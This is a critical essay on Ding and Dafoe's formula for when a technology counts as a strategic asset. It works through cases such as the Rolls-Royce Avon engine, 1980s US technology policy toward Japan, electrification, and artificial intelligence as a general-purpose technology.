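# Ding and Dafoe's logic of strategic assets: when AI warrants state strategy

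## The test: importance, externality and nationalization

A strategic asset is a good or technology that needs attention from the highest levels of the state because firms or military services acting on their own would handle it in ways that weaken the country against its rivals. Governments have called oil, steel, aircraft, computer chips and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) strategic. The label brings money and the time of senior officials, but the people who use it seldom explain why an asset qualifies.

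Ding and Dafoe proposed the test in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), when Jeffrey Ding was a doctoral candidate at Oxford and Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI there. They had posted a first draft, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), in January 2020, and *Security Studies* published the article in June 2021. Ding wrote in *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, that it was his first journal article. By the time of The Wire China's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Spread of AI* (2024), he was teaching at George Washington University and had written a book on technology and the rise of great powers.

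Ding and Dafoe set out to clear up vagueness about which goods and technologies are "strategic". In 1985 the political scientist David Baldwin complained that the argument over what counts as a strategic good was already thirty years old. In October 2018 the US Treasury began closer screening of foreign investment in "critical technologies", including "emerging and foundational technologies" that no one had yet defined. The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022), published after Ding and Dafoe's article, still listed "Which technologies would fall on either side of the cut line?" among the open questions about separating the two economies. Honest confusion is only part of the problem, and in the abstract of their 2020 draft, Ding and Dafoe also blamed people who use the word "strategic" rhetorically to push their own agendas.

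### Three earlier answers

Ding and Dafoe argue against equating "strategic" with "military", as many writers do, because armies need plenty of things no head of government has to think about. Their example is the M240 machine gun. Infantry platoons and armoured vehicles need it, but most nations can easily build or buy it, so ordinary procurement is enough. The economist Thomas Schelling took the military view in 1958, when he wrote that goods are strategic only if a country can use them in war or turn them into something it can. US export controls on goods and technology rest on much the same idea, since officials look at military uses and military users.

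Another group of scholars looks at substitutes. In a 1957 dissertation, Theodore Osgood defined a strategic good as one for which demand barely responds to price and no substitute is available. Norrin Ripsman and Jean-Marc Blanchard later built on this definition with a four-part test, which they applied to trade between Britain and Germany before the First World War, asking which goods were essential and whether substitutes could have softened a cutoff. Ding and Dafoe admire the test and incorporate it into their own, but it misses every problem other than a cutoff, such as a country's own firms investing too little in a technology. Scholars in this group also rarely ask whether the damage falls on only one side, though a natural disaster that cut off oil equally to two warring states would give neither an advantage.

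The strategic trade theorists, whose work Paul Krugman collected in a 1986 volume, did look at domestic investment, studying industries in which early entrants gain a lasting advantage or knowledge spills over to benefit other industries. Ding and Dafoe adopt both ideas but object that the strategic trade literature mostly stays within economics and leaves out the armed forces. They also object that it tends to treat barriers to entry and spillovers as one problem, although they are different and may need different policies.

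### The formula

Ding and Dafoe reduce their answer to one line:

Strategic level of an asset = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport scores higher than high-end fashion because it contributes more to economic growth.

An externality is a gain or loss that a decision brings to someone other than the firm or military service making it. A company that pays for research into a foundational technology captures only part of the benefit, because other companies learn from it too, so it spends less than would be best for the country. Economists usually apply the term to firms, but Ding and Dafoe extend it to the armed forces, where a navy, for example, has little reason to consider whether its choices help the air force.

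Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality affects rival nations differently, not state ownership. Basic medical research has large spillovers, but they also reach rivals, so it scores lower on nationalization. A government may still have good reason to fund such research, because its people gain in absolute terms.

An asset can be highly important without being highly strategic. Ding and Dafoe say in a footnote that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states have already taken all the wider effects into account. Taken strictly, this means that successful policy lowers an asset's strategic level, which is odd if "strategic" means "vital". But it fits their view that the level changes with how fast technology crosses borders and what a state is trying to achieve. They write mainly for a great power that wants economic and military strength relative to its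 peers. A state that relied on cultural appeal might reasonably count the Hollywood film industry as a strategic asset.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors because they hold that each is necessary and the three together are sufficient. If one factor is zero, the product is zero, however high the others are. Adding the factors would let a very important asset qualify on importance alone, which is roughly the mistake they find in the military view. For example, on invented scores from 0 to 1, an asset with 0.9 for importance, 0.1 for externality and 0.9 for nationalization has a product of 0.081. An asset with 0.5 on all three has a product of 0.125 and ranks higher, although its sum is lower (1.5 against 1.9).

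The choice of formula matters more than Ding and Dafoe suggest. In a footnote, they treat the product as one way to express the idea and graded versions of necessary and sufficient conditions as another. A common way to grade such conditions is to use the lowest score. An asset that scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 has a product of 0.324, while one that scores 0.5 on all three factors has a product of only 0.125. But the first asset's lowest score is 0.4, below the second's 0.5, so the two methods rank the assets in opposite order.

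Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. In the cumulative logic, early leads, scale or learning build high barriers to entry. In the infrastructure logic, an asset's makers cannot capture the wide benefits it brings to a national economy or military. In the dependency logic, an asset is essential, hard to replace and vulnerable to a supply cutoff. They sorted nine examples by logic and scored each factor 1 for high or 0 for low, listing the scores in the order of the formula. They acknowledge that this is a simplification.

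| Logic | Important only (1, 0, 0) | Important, with an externality that rivals share (1, 1, 0) | High on all three (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel, since the 1990s | ITER, since 1985 | Aircraft engines, since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology, since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits, since 1980 |

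Steel and wheat matter to any industrial economy, but on this coding neither now comes with a large externality. Without one, rivals have nothing to gain or lose unequally, so steel and wheat fail on both externality and nationalization. ITER, a project of thirty-five nations to show that fusion power can work on a large scale, fails only on nationalization. Any competitor would face enormous barriers to entry, yet whatever ITER achieves will spread across its members. The ozone layer also fails only on nationalization, because it has no substitute but its loss would hurt rivals alike. None of the nine fails on importance, but Ding and Dafoe give an example elsewhere of something that would. A new brewing technique that improves with practice might keep competitors out for years without affecting the power of nations.

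The least secure entry is recombinant DNA technology, the joining of genetic material from different sources. Ding and Dafoe cite a study of its potential to raise productivity in many sectors, which supports a high score on externality. But the study does not establish whether the gains stayed in one country, which is the only difference between this technology and the basic science in the cell to its left. Ding and Dafoe argue that the benefits of many such inventions cluster geographically. They also cite the economist Wolfgang Keller, who found that local spillovers still matter but that the rate at which they fade with distance had fallen by 20 percent. The more slowly spillovers fade with distance, the fewer technologies of this kind pass the test.

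### How each externality works

Aircraft engines illustrate the cumulative logic. A newcomer must spend heavily on research and development for years before it can sell anything, while established makers learn from each engine they build. A firm that counts only its own returns may well stay out, even if the country would be better off with an engine industry. The barrier is so high that, even with government support, China's defence firms lagged behind the leading producers. In other fields, part of the barrier is knowledge held only within organisations. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that few countries have stealth fighters because the know-how is held in the collective memory of those who make and use them, so a rival could not get it by buying a licence, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

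"Externality" is a slightly strained word for this. Ding and Dafoe note that the profits go to the firms that get over the barrier, and profits a firm collects itself are not an externality. The externality must be some other benefit that a hesitant newcomer leaves out of its calculations, such as the security of having a supplier at home. Ding and Dafoe are clearer on what the logic excludes. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a resource cumulative when it helps its owner protect or acquire other resources. By that definition, uranium ore became more cumulative with the atomic bomb. Ding and Dafoe would say that it became more important. One nation's investment in uranium did not make it harder for other nations to get their own, unless that nation tried to corner the world market.

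Ding and Dafoe's military case of the infrastructure logic is radar between 1930 and 1945. By their account, Germany started with more advanced sets than Britain. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force, and no one properly linked the radar units, the fighter units and the command. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up to meet them. The British had meanwhile built radar into a working air-defence system, which meant agreeing on a standard way to report the number, course and heading of approaching aircraft. Most of radar's value lay in what it did for other parts of the armed forces, and a navy that considered only its own needs had no reason to fund those uses. The civilian case is railroads in the United States between 1850 and 1890, which let workers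 move, let factories grow and carried perishable food to distant markets. The railroad companies could charge for only some of these benefits.

Under the dependency logic, an externality arises because a firm that buys a cheap foreign input weighs its price and perhaps some delay, but does not bear the nation's whole loss if a hostile power cuts off the supply. Before the First World War, Germany bought nitrates, which it needed for explosives, from Chile, the source of almost 80 percent of the world's supply. The British naval blockade then stopped the shipments. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not found a way to make nitrogen compounds synthetically. This invention also explains why they call nitrates strategic only from 1914 to 1918. A substitute reduces the externality even if the army still needs as many explosives.

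Oil fits all three logics, as do chips in Ding and Dafoe's view. It fits the cumulative logic because a handful of large companies came to dominate the world industry. It also improved transport and machinery across whole economies and armed forces, a wider benefit than any one user had reason to pay for. Modern states burn so much oil that it is difficult to stockpile, which leaves importers exposed if supplies are cut off. Japan got 80 percent of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941, which had a devastating effect on its forces.

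Two of these logics conflicted when Winston Churchill decided, shortly before the First World War, whether the Royal Navy should switch from coal to oil. Ships that burned oil were faster, more efficient and able to operate over a wider area, which would extend the reach of the whole military. But Britain mined plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from distant countries. To gain the infrastructure benefit, Churchill had to accept a new dependency.

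The formula is not much help with a choice like that. It has one term for externality, and Ding and Dafoe give no rule for combining several externalities. They say only that an asset with more than one logic is more strategic, all else being equal. For Churchill, the gain in speed and the danger of a cutoff would both raise oil's score. A high score would have shown that the matter warranted his attention, but not whether to convert the fleet.

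### Scores without a scale

Ding and Dafoe don't give units for the three factors or a cutoff above which an asset counts as strategic, so two careful analysts could agree on every fact about an industry and still score it differently.

At least part of the problem can be measured. The US Geological Survey (USGS) advises on the official US list of critical minerals. According to its *Mineral Supply Risk Analysis*, it scored the risk to each mineral for the 2022 list on three factors of its own: the chance of disruption, American reliance on other countries, and the mineral's importance to industry. It calculated importance from each industry's spending on the mineral relative to its profit, and from the industry's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP). For the next list, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*,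 estimated the risk in dollars. They modelled more than 1,200 scenarios for 84 mineral commodities. In each, the United States loses its net imports of one mineral from one country for a year. They estimated the effect on GDP, weighted it by the scenario's probability, and recommended any mineral with an expected loss above $2 million a year. The results ranged from a loss of nearly $4.5 billion to a gain of $33 million. A mineral below the threshold could still qualify if the United States had only one domestic producer.

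This is far more exact than anything in Ding and Dafoe, but it covers only dependency, and it does not quite measure their factors. The GDP figure does not isolate the externality, because it includes losses that a mineral's buyers would suffer themselves and so have some reason to insure against. It also does not compare the American loss with a rival's. The cutoff did not settle which minerals made the list. Nassar and colleagues recommended dropping arsenic and tellurium, but the final list kept all 50 minerals from 2022 and added ten, according to the USGS's *About the 2025 List of Critical Minerals*. When the Department of the Interior released the draft, it pointed out that its Secretary has broad authority to include minerals beyond those the method picks out.

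Arguably a deeper difficulty is that importance and externality are hard to tell apart. They are fairly easy to separate for dependency, where a country can ask how much its army needs nitrates and, separately, how many countries sell them. But for infrastructure they overlap. Railroads were important to the American economy largely because of what they did for farms, factories and workers, and those same effects are the externality. An analyst who includes them under both headings double-counts them, and multiplying importance by externality magnifies the error.

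The product of the three factors would stand for a real quantity if importance were the total value of an asset, externality the share of that value which the decision-maker does not capture, and nationalization the share of that uncaptured value kept from rivals. An asset worth 100, with 30 percent uncaptured and half of that kept from rivals, would score 15. Ding and Dafoe do not define their factors this way. They refer to the externality's existence and character, and it is not clear that a barrier to entry or the risk of a blockade can be expressed as a share of an asset's value.

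Ding and Dafoe defend the theory as a diagnostic aid. They borrow the idea from Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied deterrence and thought that theory could help policymakers assess a situation without dictating what to do next. Ding and Dafoe concede in the published abstract that the framework "cannot resolve debates about strategic assets", but they offer a vocabulary for conducting them. They also accept that the theory cannot be fully tested. A state that picks its strategic assets well should, other things being equal, grow richer and stronger, but too many other things affect wealth and power for anyone to isolate the effect. To the objection that the theory lacks clear cutoffs, they answer that even concepts scholars have worked on for much longer have grey zones. Political scientists still disagree, for example, about whether Malawi is a democracy.

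The comparison is fair up to a point, but an official with a budget often cannot leave a case unsettled as scholars can. When the line is blurred, an industry that wants a subsidy also has good reason to claim that it is strategic, which is the rhetorical use of the word that Ding and Dafoe complained of in their draft. The test does let the official ask the industry's lobbyists two awkward questions: which benefit do firms fail to capture, and why would it not reach rivals too? People who made such claims for American industry in the 1980s, when Japan was the rival, often had no good answers.

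Showing that an asset is strategic is not enough to justify industrial policy, because governments can fail just as markets can. Officials may back the wrong firms, or protect an industry long after the reason for protecting it has gone. Anyone proposing a subsidy or an export control still has to show that it would do better than leaving firms and military services alone, and the formula has no term for that comparison.

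## A British jet engine and the US rivalry with Japan

Ding and Dafoe illustrated the test with past government decisions. The 2020 draft of *The Logic of Strategic Assets* contained two cases, a British jet engine and American technology policy toward Japan, but the published article kept only the second. The jet engine case is still useful because it shows that nationalization is hard to score when a country's allies are also its competitors.

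### Clothing, aircraft and the Avon engine

In the early 1950s the United States and its Western European allies jointly restricted exports to Communist countries, and American officials wanted to restrict anything with a military use. Schelling spelled out that criterion in 1958 to dispute it. He argued that a country can move workers and money between industries, so any export should be judged by how many aircraft the Soviet Union would end up with.

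Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet workers who build one aircraft could make 100 coats instead, and that an aircraft costs as much abroad as 200 coats. Instead of importing one aircraft, the Soviet Union could import 200 coats and move the workers who would have made them into aircraft factories, where they could build two aircraft. An embargo on aircraft but not coats would then leave the more useful import available. Schelling concluded that even the "most peace-like of civilian goods" could be strategic if the Russians wanted them and found them difficult to produce.

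Ding and Dafoe accept this for the Soviet aircraft industry as a whole. It was more efficient than the British and German industries, measured by engine horsepower per employee. They found no comparable figure for Soviet clothing factories but think it very unlikely that those did better. They answer that an industry average hides differences between particular technologies. Schelling's exchange works only for things a country knows how to make. If Soviet engineers could not design a certain engine, extra workers from the clothing factories would not help.

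The engine they had in mind was the Rolls-Royce Avon. It used axial flow, in which air passes straight through the engine, a more efficient arrangement than the centrifugal design of earlier British jets. It was Rolls-Royce's first axial-flow jet engine, as Fandom's *Rolls-Royce Avon* states, not the first ever, as the draft claims. The Avon powered most of the bombers with which Britain threatened nuclear retaliation, and it was about to power the second version of the Comet, the world's first jet airliner, built by the British firm de Havilland. These military and commercial uses establish the engine's importance. For externality, Ding and Dafoe invoke the cumulative logic, since the engine came out of years of Anglo-American work that Moscow had not matched.

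Keeping the engine secret mostly protected the United States, which the most advanced Soviet bombers could not yet reach. But the gains from selling airliners went mostly to Britain, where officials expected de Havilland's early lead to grow into a large share of the world market.

Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* describes a recent precedent for American fears. In 1946 the Soviet Union ordered 20 of Rolls-Royce's earlier Nene and Derwent engines, and the deeply indebted British government approved the sale. Within 18 months of the first shipment, Soviet technicians had put exact copies of the Nene into the first MiG-15 fighters, which American pilots soon faced over Korea.

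In 1952 Britain announced that it would sell Avon-powered Comets to any non-Communist country. American diplomats argued that their country's part in developing the engine gave it a say over exports, and the dispute lasted nearly two years, according to Engel's *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (2000). As safeguards, Britain offered to have British technicians do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for the engine's first 18 months of service, and to transport spare engines only in British ships. Officials considered chaining the spares to the floor but decided that this was excessive.

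The division of gains doesn't fully explain either government's motives. Smithsonian magazine reports that an American negotiator privately admitted his side was under pressure from the US aircraft industry. A delay would have given Boeing and Douglas time to catch up. The British pointed out that the Pentagon planned to sell European air forces fighters with similar engines, even though London thought those air forces were full of Communist sympathizers.

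The draft's definition of nationalization counts "the nation and one's allies" as one side. No single score fits the Avon, because Britain and the United States were allies against the Soviet Union but rivals in the airliner market. An analyst would have to score the engine separately for each country and for security and trade, and would again have no rule for combining the results.

In Ding and Dafoe's account, the dispute ended in 1954 when the Soviets unexpectedly showed that they had built engines more powerful than the Avon without copying it. They did so by flying a formation of large new bombers over Red Square at the May Day parade. The draft leaves out the Comet explosions, which Smithsonian magazine reports. One Comet exploded after leaving Rome in January, and Britain grounded the fleet when another exploded less than four months later. The cause was metal fatigue combined with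 problems in pressurizing the cabin, and it took years to fix. Engel writes in *Controlling Globalism's Reach*, a later paper on British aviation, that Britain lost its lead in jets with the Comet. So by May 1954 Britain had few airliner sales to defend, and the United States had little secrecy left to protect.

Ding and Dafoe call this ending anticlimactic and say that one must judge a strategic label by what people knew at the time. That standard is fair to the officials of 1952, but it makes a score under the cumulative logic only as accurate as a government's guess about how far its rival lags behind, and here the guess was badly wrong.

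### Choosing technologies against Japan

By the late 1980s, American technology officials were worried about competition from Japan, another ally. Between 1987 and 1991, groups from government, industry, universities and labour published more than a dozen reports listing technologies they considered critical. Mary Mogee reviewed six of the lists and found that they defined technology broadly and differed in their criteria and time horizons. Most had "little or no guiding theoretical framework".

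Policy sometimes matched the theory. Supercomputers were a small business, with worldwide sales of about $1.5 billion a year according to a 1992 estimate, yet the United States fought Japan hard over them. Ding and Dafoe think it was right to. Makers learned from each generation of machines how to build the next, and an early market share let them build up software libraries. By 1993 American firms had 85 percent of the European public-sector market, though they could not break into Japan's protected one. Steel was a far larger industry, so a ranking by size would have put it ahead of supercomputers, and American producers were losing sales at home to imports. But steelmaking know-how had spread to many countries, and the United States was more willing to make concessions on steel.

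The Pentagon also had reason to worry about gallium arsenide, a semiconductor material used in missile guidance and radar. About three-quarters of the supply for one important type of transistor came from abroad, mainly from Japanese companies. As with Churchill's oil, though, the foreign parts often made the weapons better.

The clearest error Ding and Dafoe report concerns trade statistics. They write that a 1986 Department of Commerce report claimed a $2.6 billion deficit in high-tech trade, which led to the creation of several councils and commissions. The department counted everything that a "high-tech" industry made, and its category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, Ding and Dafoe write, a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus.

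These figures are inconsistent. *Measuring the Trade Balance in Advanced Technology Products*, written for the Census Bureau by Abbott, McGuckin and colleagues (1989), compares the two ways of counting. It puts the deficit for all of 1986 at $2.6 billion, so 1986 is probably the year of the trade, not of the report. It gives these balances, in billions of dollars:

| Year | All products of high-tech industries | High-tech products only | Low-tech products of high-tech industries |
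|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 0.8 |
| 1985 | 3.6 | 23.9 | −18.4 |
| 1986 | −2.6 | 15.6 | −16.6 |
| 1987 | 0.6 | 19.4 | −16.7 |

The table shows nothing close to a $17 billion deficit by industry, or a surplus as small as $3.5 billion by product. The nearest match is the deficit in low-tech products for 1986 or 1987. Ding and Dafoe took both figures from a later paper by Abbott (1991), and the figures may measure something else, such as a change over several years. Neither is a recalculation of the $2.6 billion deficit, although Ding and Dafoe's wording implies that both are.

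The correct comparison supports Ding and Dafoe's point better than the one they printed. In 1986 the US had a high-tech trade deficit of $2.6 billion when counted by industry, but a surplus of $15.6 billion when counted by product. The choice of categories doesn't fully explain the alarm, though, because the surplus in high-tech products shrank by more than $8 billion between 1985 and 1986. Cash registers don't explain most of the gap between the two figures. High-tech goods already made up 62 percent of imports in the office-machine category in 1982 and 85 percent by 1987, so most of the low-tech deficit must have come from other industries.

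Counting products doesn't identify strategic assets either. The Census analysts chose ten fields, such as aerospace and biotechnology, and judged for themselves whether a product contained a significant amount of leading-edge technology. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might produce a somewhat different list. The analysts didn't consider whether the makers failed to capture some of the benefits, or whether rivals shared them. The measure is still in use after the quarrel with Japan, but the results are no longer reassuring. *The Alarming Performance of US Advanced Technology Product Trade* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, describes a significant deterioration in this trade over the past decade.

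*Technological and Trade Competition*, a comparison of the United States, Japan and Germany, raises a more basic objection to sorting sectors into high and low technology. Some sectors mainly use innovations developed in other sectors, so a country's strength depends on the links between sectors. Ding and Dafoe likewise note that parts of the textile and food-processing industries were by then as technologically advanced as electronics.

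Their second false positive is biotechnology, which appeared on four of the six lists that Mogee reviewed. None of those reports checked whether federal funding was already enough. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that Congress consider moving money from basic biomedical research, where private efforts were succeeding, to uses in agriculture, chemicals and waste management. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the lists treated a set of techniques as one industry. But their own table gives recombinant DNA, one of the field's main techniques, the top rating on all three factors. The lists seem to have included the right technology without identifying where it needed public money, which is a lesser mistake than a false positive.

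Machine tools are a better example. In 1986 the US government declared the whole industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports to the United States from Japan and other countries. But many of the tools were standard models that firms in several countries could supply. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan for some types, and the limits held them back too. Ding and Dafoe would have concentrated on a few kinds that Japan did dominate, such as grinders for ceramics.

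Officials also overlooked assets that mattered. In November 1988 Avtex, an American company, announced it was closing because of foreign competition. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre the United States needed for missiles and rockets. Other fibres could have replaced it, but testing and certifying them would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last, so officials and aerospace companies negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. Because the supplier was American, the case extends the dependency logic beyond a hostile cutoff. Ding and Dafoe accept this in a footnote because an accident or natural disaster can also stop a sole supplier.

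The published article gives a second false negative, the Pentagon's software, which programmers had written in some 400 languages and variants. This case fits the infrastructure logic. A common language would have made programs easier to share and maintain across the armed forces, but each office that switched would have paid for the change itself while much of the benefit went to others.

### Judging the cases

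This reasoning is somewhat circular. Ding and Dafoe call a label mistaken when the asset fails their test, so the cases can hardly count against the test. But some of the mistakes are visible without it. Census analysts found the flaw in the trade statistics without a theory of strategic assets, and limits that held back alternatives to Japanese machine tools were, by any standard, a poor way to reduce dependence on Japan. The verdict on biotechnology depends much more on the framework.

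Ding and Dafoe also chose their own cases, from periods of unusually heavy debate about strategic goods. Those periods supplied many documents, but also a lot of confused reasoning to correct. Ding and Dafoe don't estimate how often officials judged correctly, or how many of the errors their test would have prevented.

Ding and Dafoe chose the Japanese case partly because enough time had passed to see whether the labels were prescient. This fits poorly with their treatment of the Avon, where they insisted on judging by what people knew at the time. Hindsight is also unreliable here, because Japan's economy slumped in the 1990s after its property and stock-market bubble burst. An American official who had rejected every list in 1988 might have looked wise ten years later, whatever the merits of the lists.

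The draft at one point calls the two cases "a crucial test" of the framework's analytical value, which is too strong. Ding and Dafoe are more careful at the end of the Japanese case, where they say the cases do not evaluate the claim that states grow richer and stronger by handling strategic assets well. That claim rests on theory and on what policymakers have long been trying to do. The cases show only that people were confused, and that clearer concepts could have improved policy if the claim is true. This largely answers the charge of circularity but leaves the claim untested. In a fairer test, independent analysts would score every technology on the old lists, using only documents from the time, and then check which ones later ran into underinvestment or supply failures.

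### Why governments intervene anyway

Ding and Dafoe mostly ask when a state should pay attention. In *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2025) instead explain why states do intervene, using five factors: market conditions, domestic politics, the characteristics of the technology, international rules and institutions, and the balance of power between states. They do not cite Ding and Dafoe, although both pairs draw on earlier writers such as Albert Hirschman, who studied how trade creates dependence.

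Much of the first and third factors overlaps with Ding and Dafoe's theory. Aggarwal and Reddie expect governments to intervene where barriers to entry are high, where supply is vulnerable, and where a technology has wide effects on other industries, which roughly matches the three strategic logics. Following Marc Busch, who studied trade policy in high-technology industries, they also expect a government to be more likely to step in when the benefits stay at home, which is close to nationalization. But they use these conditions to help predict what a government will do, not to judge whether it is wise to do so.

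Aggarwal and Reddie's main addition is domestic politics. They distinguish strong states, whose officials can resist lobbying and carry out long-term plans, from weak ones, which may protect an uncompetitive industry because it has influence. Ding and Dafoe mention interest groups as a source of inflated claims, and they concede in a footnote that President Trump may have imposed the 2018 steel tariffs to please voters at home. But their formula leaves out such motives, so it can be used to classify a tariff as a mistake but not to explain why a government wanted it.

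A South Korean case that Aggarwal and Reddie summarize shows why this matters even when the asset passes the test. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three materials that Korean chipmakers needed, after a Korean court ruling on reparations for wartime forced labour. The dependence was real, and South Korea responded with a large programme to make such materials at home. Min Gyo Koo found that the ministry in charge was politically captured, set no clear milestones and ended up supporting "zombie" firms.

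The five factors have their own weakness, since they can support opposite policies. Aggarwal and Reddie say that wide benefits to other industries may lead a government to subsidize a technology, or to leave it alone so it can spread. Because the model doesn't weight the factors, it can fit almost any decision after the fact. It is more useful for comparing governments that face the same threat and respond differently.

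## AI as a general-purpose technology

AI is harder to assess than supercomputers or rayon fibre, whose makers an American official could look for in 1988, because it is a set of techniques that go into many products. Ding and Dafoe treat it as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, keeps improving and changes many sectors through further inventions built on it. In the published version of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, they concluded that all three strategic logics apply to AI. They thought the infrastructure logic mattered most, but that the dependency logic was getting disproportionate attention. They suggested it got this attention partly because scholars of economic statecraft mostly study trade and financial sanctions, which work by cutting a country off from something.

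### The 2021 verdict

The infrastructure logic applies because much of AI's value comes from what others do with it. Suppose a company could improve an AI system for $100 million. It would earn $70 million from the improvement, and other firms would gain $80 million by building on it. The country would gain $50 million overall, but the company would lose $30 million, so it would not make the investment. Firms that adopt AI face a similar problem. If one spends a year working out how to reorganise around the technology, competitors may copy the result or hire away its staff.

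Armed forces have to reorganise too. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Pentagon was already using autonomous systems but had not changed its processes enough to spread them quickly. The Pentagon had the same problem with its software in the 1980s, when each office would have had to pay for a change that mostly helped other offices.

Ding and Dafoe were more cautious about the cumulative logic. A platform with many users collects data and uses it to improve its AI models, which attracts more users and could keep newcomers out. They expected a leading military's advantage to vary by application. Image recognition for reconnaissance and software for planning supplies build directly on open civilian research, so a leader would struggle to stay far ahead. Advanced weapons that combine AI with other complex systems would be harder to copy. They criticized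 talk of an AI arms race for ignoring this distinction.

In the 2020 draft, Ding and Dafoe had matched the cumulative logic to big data platforms, the infrastructure logic to AI-enabled manufacturing, and the dependency logic to AI chips. The first example had little to do with AI. They conceded in a footnote that until at least 2015 most of these platforms' algorithms were simpler methods such as linear regression. They also doubted that more data would always strengthen the leader. The company with the most sensor-carrying cars on the road seemed likely to win the market for driverless-car maps, much as Google had won consumer maps, but the value of extra data might fall quickly.

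Scoring AI as a whole captures benefits that cross from one sector to another, which a list of separate assets would miss. But it comes close to a mistake Ding and Dafoe found in the American lists of the 1980s, which treated biotechnology as one industry. An official can't tell from a high score for "AI" which part of the field firms are neglecting. A government could use the score to justify subsidizing a chatbot company that already has all the investors it needs.

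### Electricity and military power

Under the infrastructure logic, AI is strategic only if its benefits stay largely within the country. Some scholars expected these benefits to spread abroad. Daniel Drezner argued that general-purpose technologies move quickly from leaders to laggards because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are low. Michael Horowitz thought commercial AI might narrow gaps between militaries, including the one between the United States and China. If these scholars are right, AI scores low on nationalization.

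In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argued that general-purpose technologies can preserve a leading military's advantage. A general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces through many separate applications and also makes the factories that supply them more productive. Both effects take a long time because organisations and workers' skills have to change. Since most uses are civilian, a military depends on civilian engineers and companies for nearly all of these gains.

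Their evidence is the spread of electricity from the mid-1800s to the First World War. Many people expected electrical super-weapons. An 1889 publication predicted engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield, and a 1911 magazine described a 1950 in which guns and explosives were as outdated as the bow and arrow. Electricity mostly changed war in less dramatic ways. Searchlights guarded harbours at night, electrical instruments let a battleship aim its heavy guns from one central position, and British radio intelligence tracked German submarines. Ding and Dafoe (2021) recount in *Engines of Power*, a preprint of the same article, that even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who held many electrical patents, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

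According to the preprint, electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919. Replacing a steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which made mass production easier.

Military electrification was slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The armed forces also had trouble keeping electricians. Shortly before the First World War, civilian electricians in the United States made about $100 a month, two and a half times what the army paid a sergeant with similar skills. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts but eventually switched to alternating current, because civilian power companies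 had done so and separate systems cost too much.

Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to find out whether the civilian industry made the difference. Britain produced far more electricity per person and had an effective system of military radio. Russia's army paid for research, trained scientists and subsidized manufacturers, yet Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for critical parts and could not replace those parts when the war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. German forces had access to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

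Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the gap without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with these. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 for British submarines there. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because submarines ran partly on electricity. Ding and Dafoe note in the preprint that Russia depended on Germany for its submarines' diesel-electric engines. They also accept that one historical case cannot establish a general rule.

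Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons. They also argue that a military needs a broad supply of AI engineers more than a few star researchers. If so, published AI research could reach every country and still benefit some militaries much more than others, which would support a high score on nationalization.

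### From assets to institutions

Ding applied similar reasoning to whole economies in his 2021 Oxford thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*, and again in 2024 in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and the article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*. In this work he examines which institutions help a technology spread, rather than which assets a state should watch.

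A review from the IMF (2024) explains that Ding is challenging the theory of leading sectors, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped to popularize. According to that theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits. Ding argues that the larger gains come from diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide use. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that AI differs from electric vehicles and quantum technology because almost every sector could use it.

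Ding tested the two explanations against each other in three industrial revolutions:

| Period | What leading-sector theory emphasizes | What Ding found |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise, late 18th and early 19th centuries | Textiles and steam engines | Cheap iron allowed machines to spread, and technical associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs |
| The United States overtakes Britain before 1914 | Chemicals and electricity, with Germany strong in chemicals | American industry spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely |
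| Japan's challenge in the late 20th century | Consumer electronics, where Japan led | Computers spread further and faster in the United States |

In each case, Ding credits "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a technology requires. This ranged from evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees. He also used statistics from more countries to test whether those with more software engineering training use computers more. Japan is the most informative case, because leading-sector theory predicted that it would overtake the United States and it did not.

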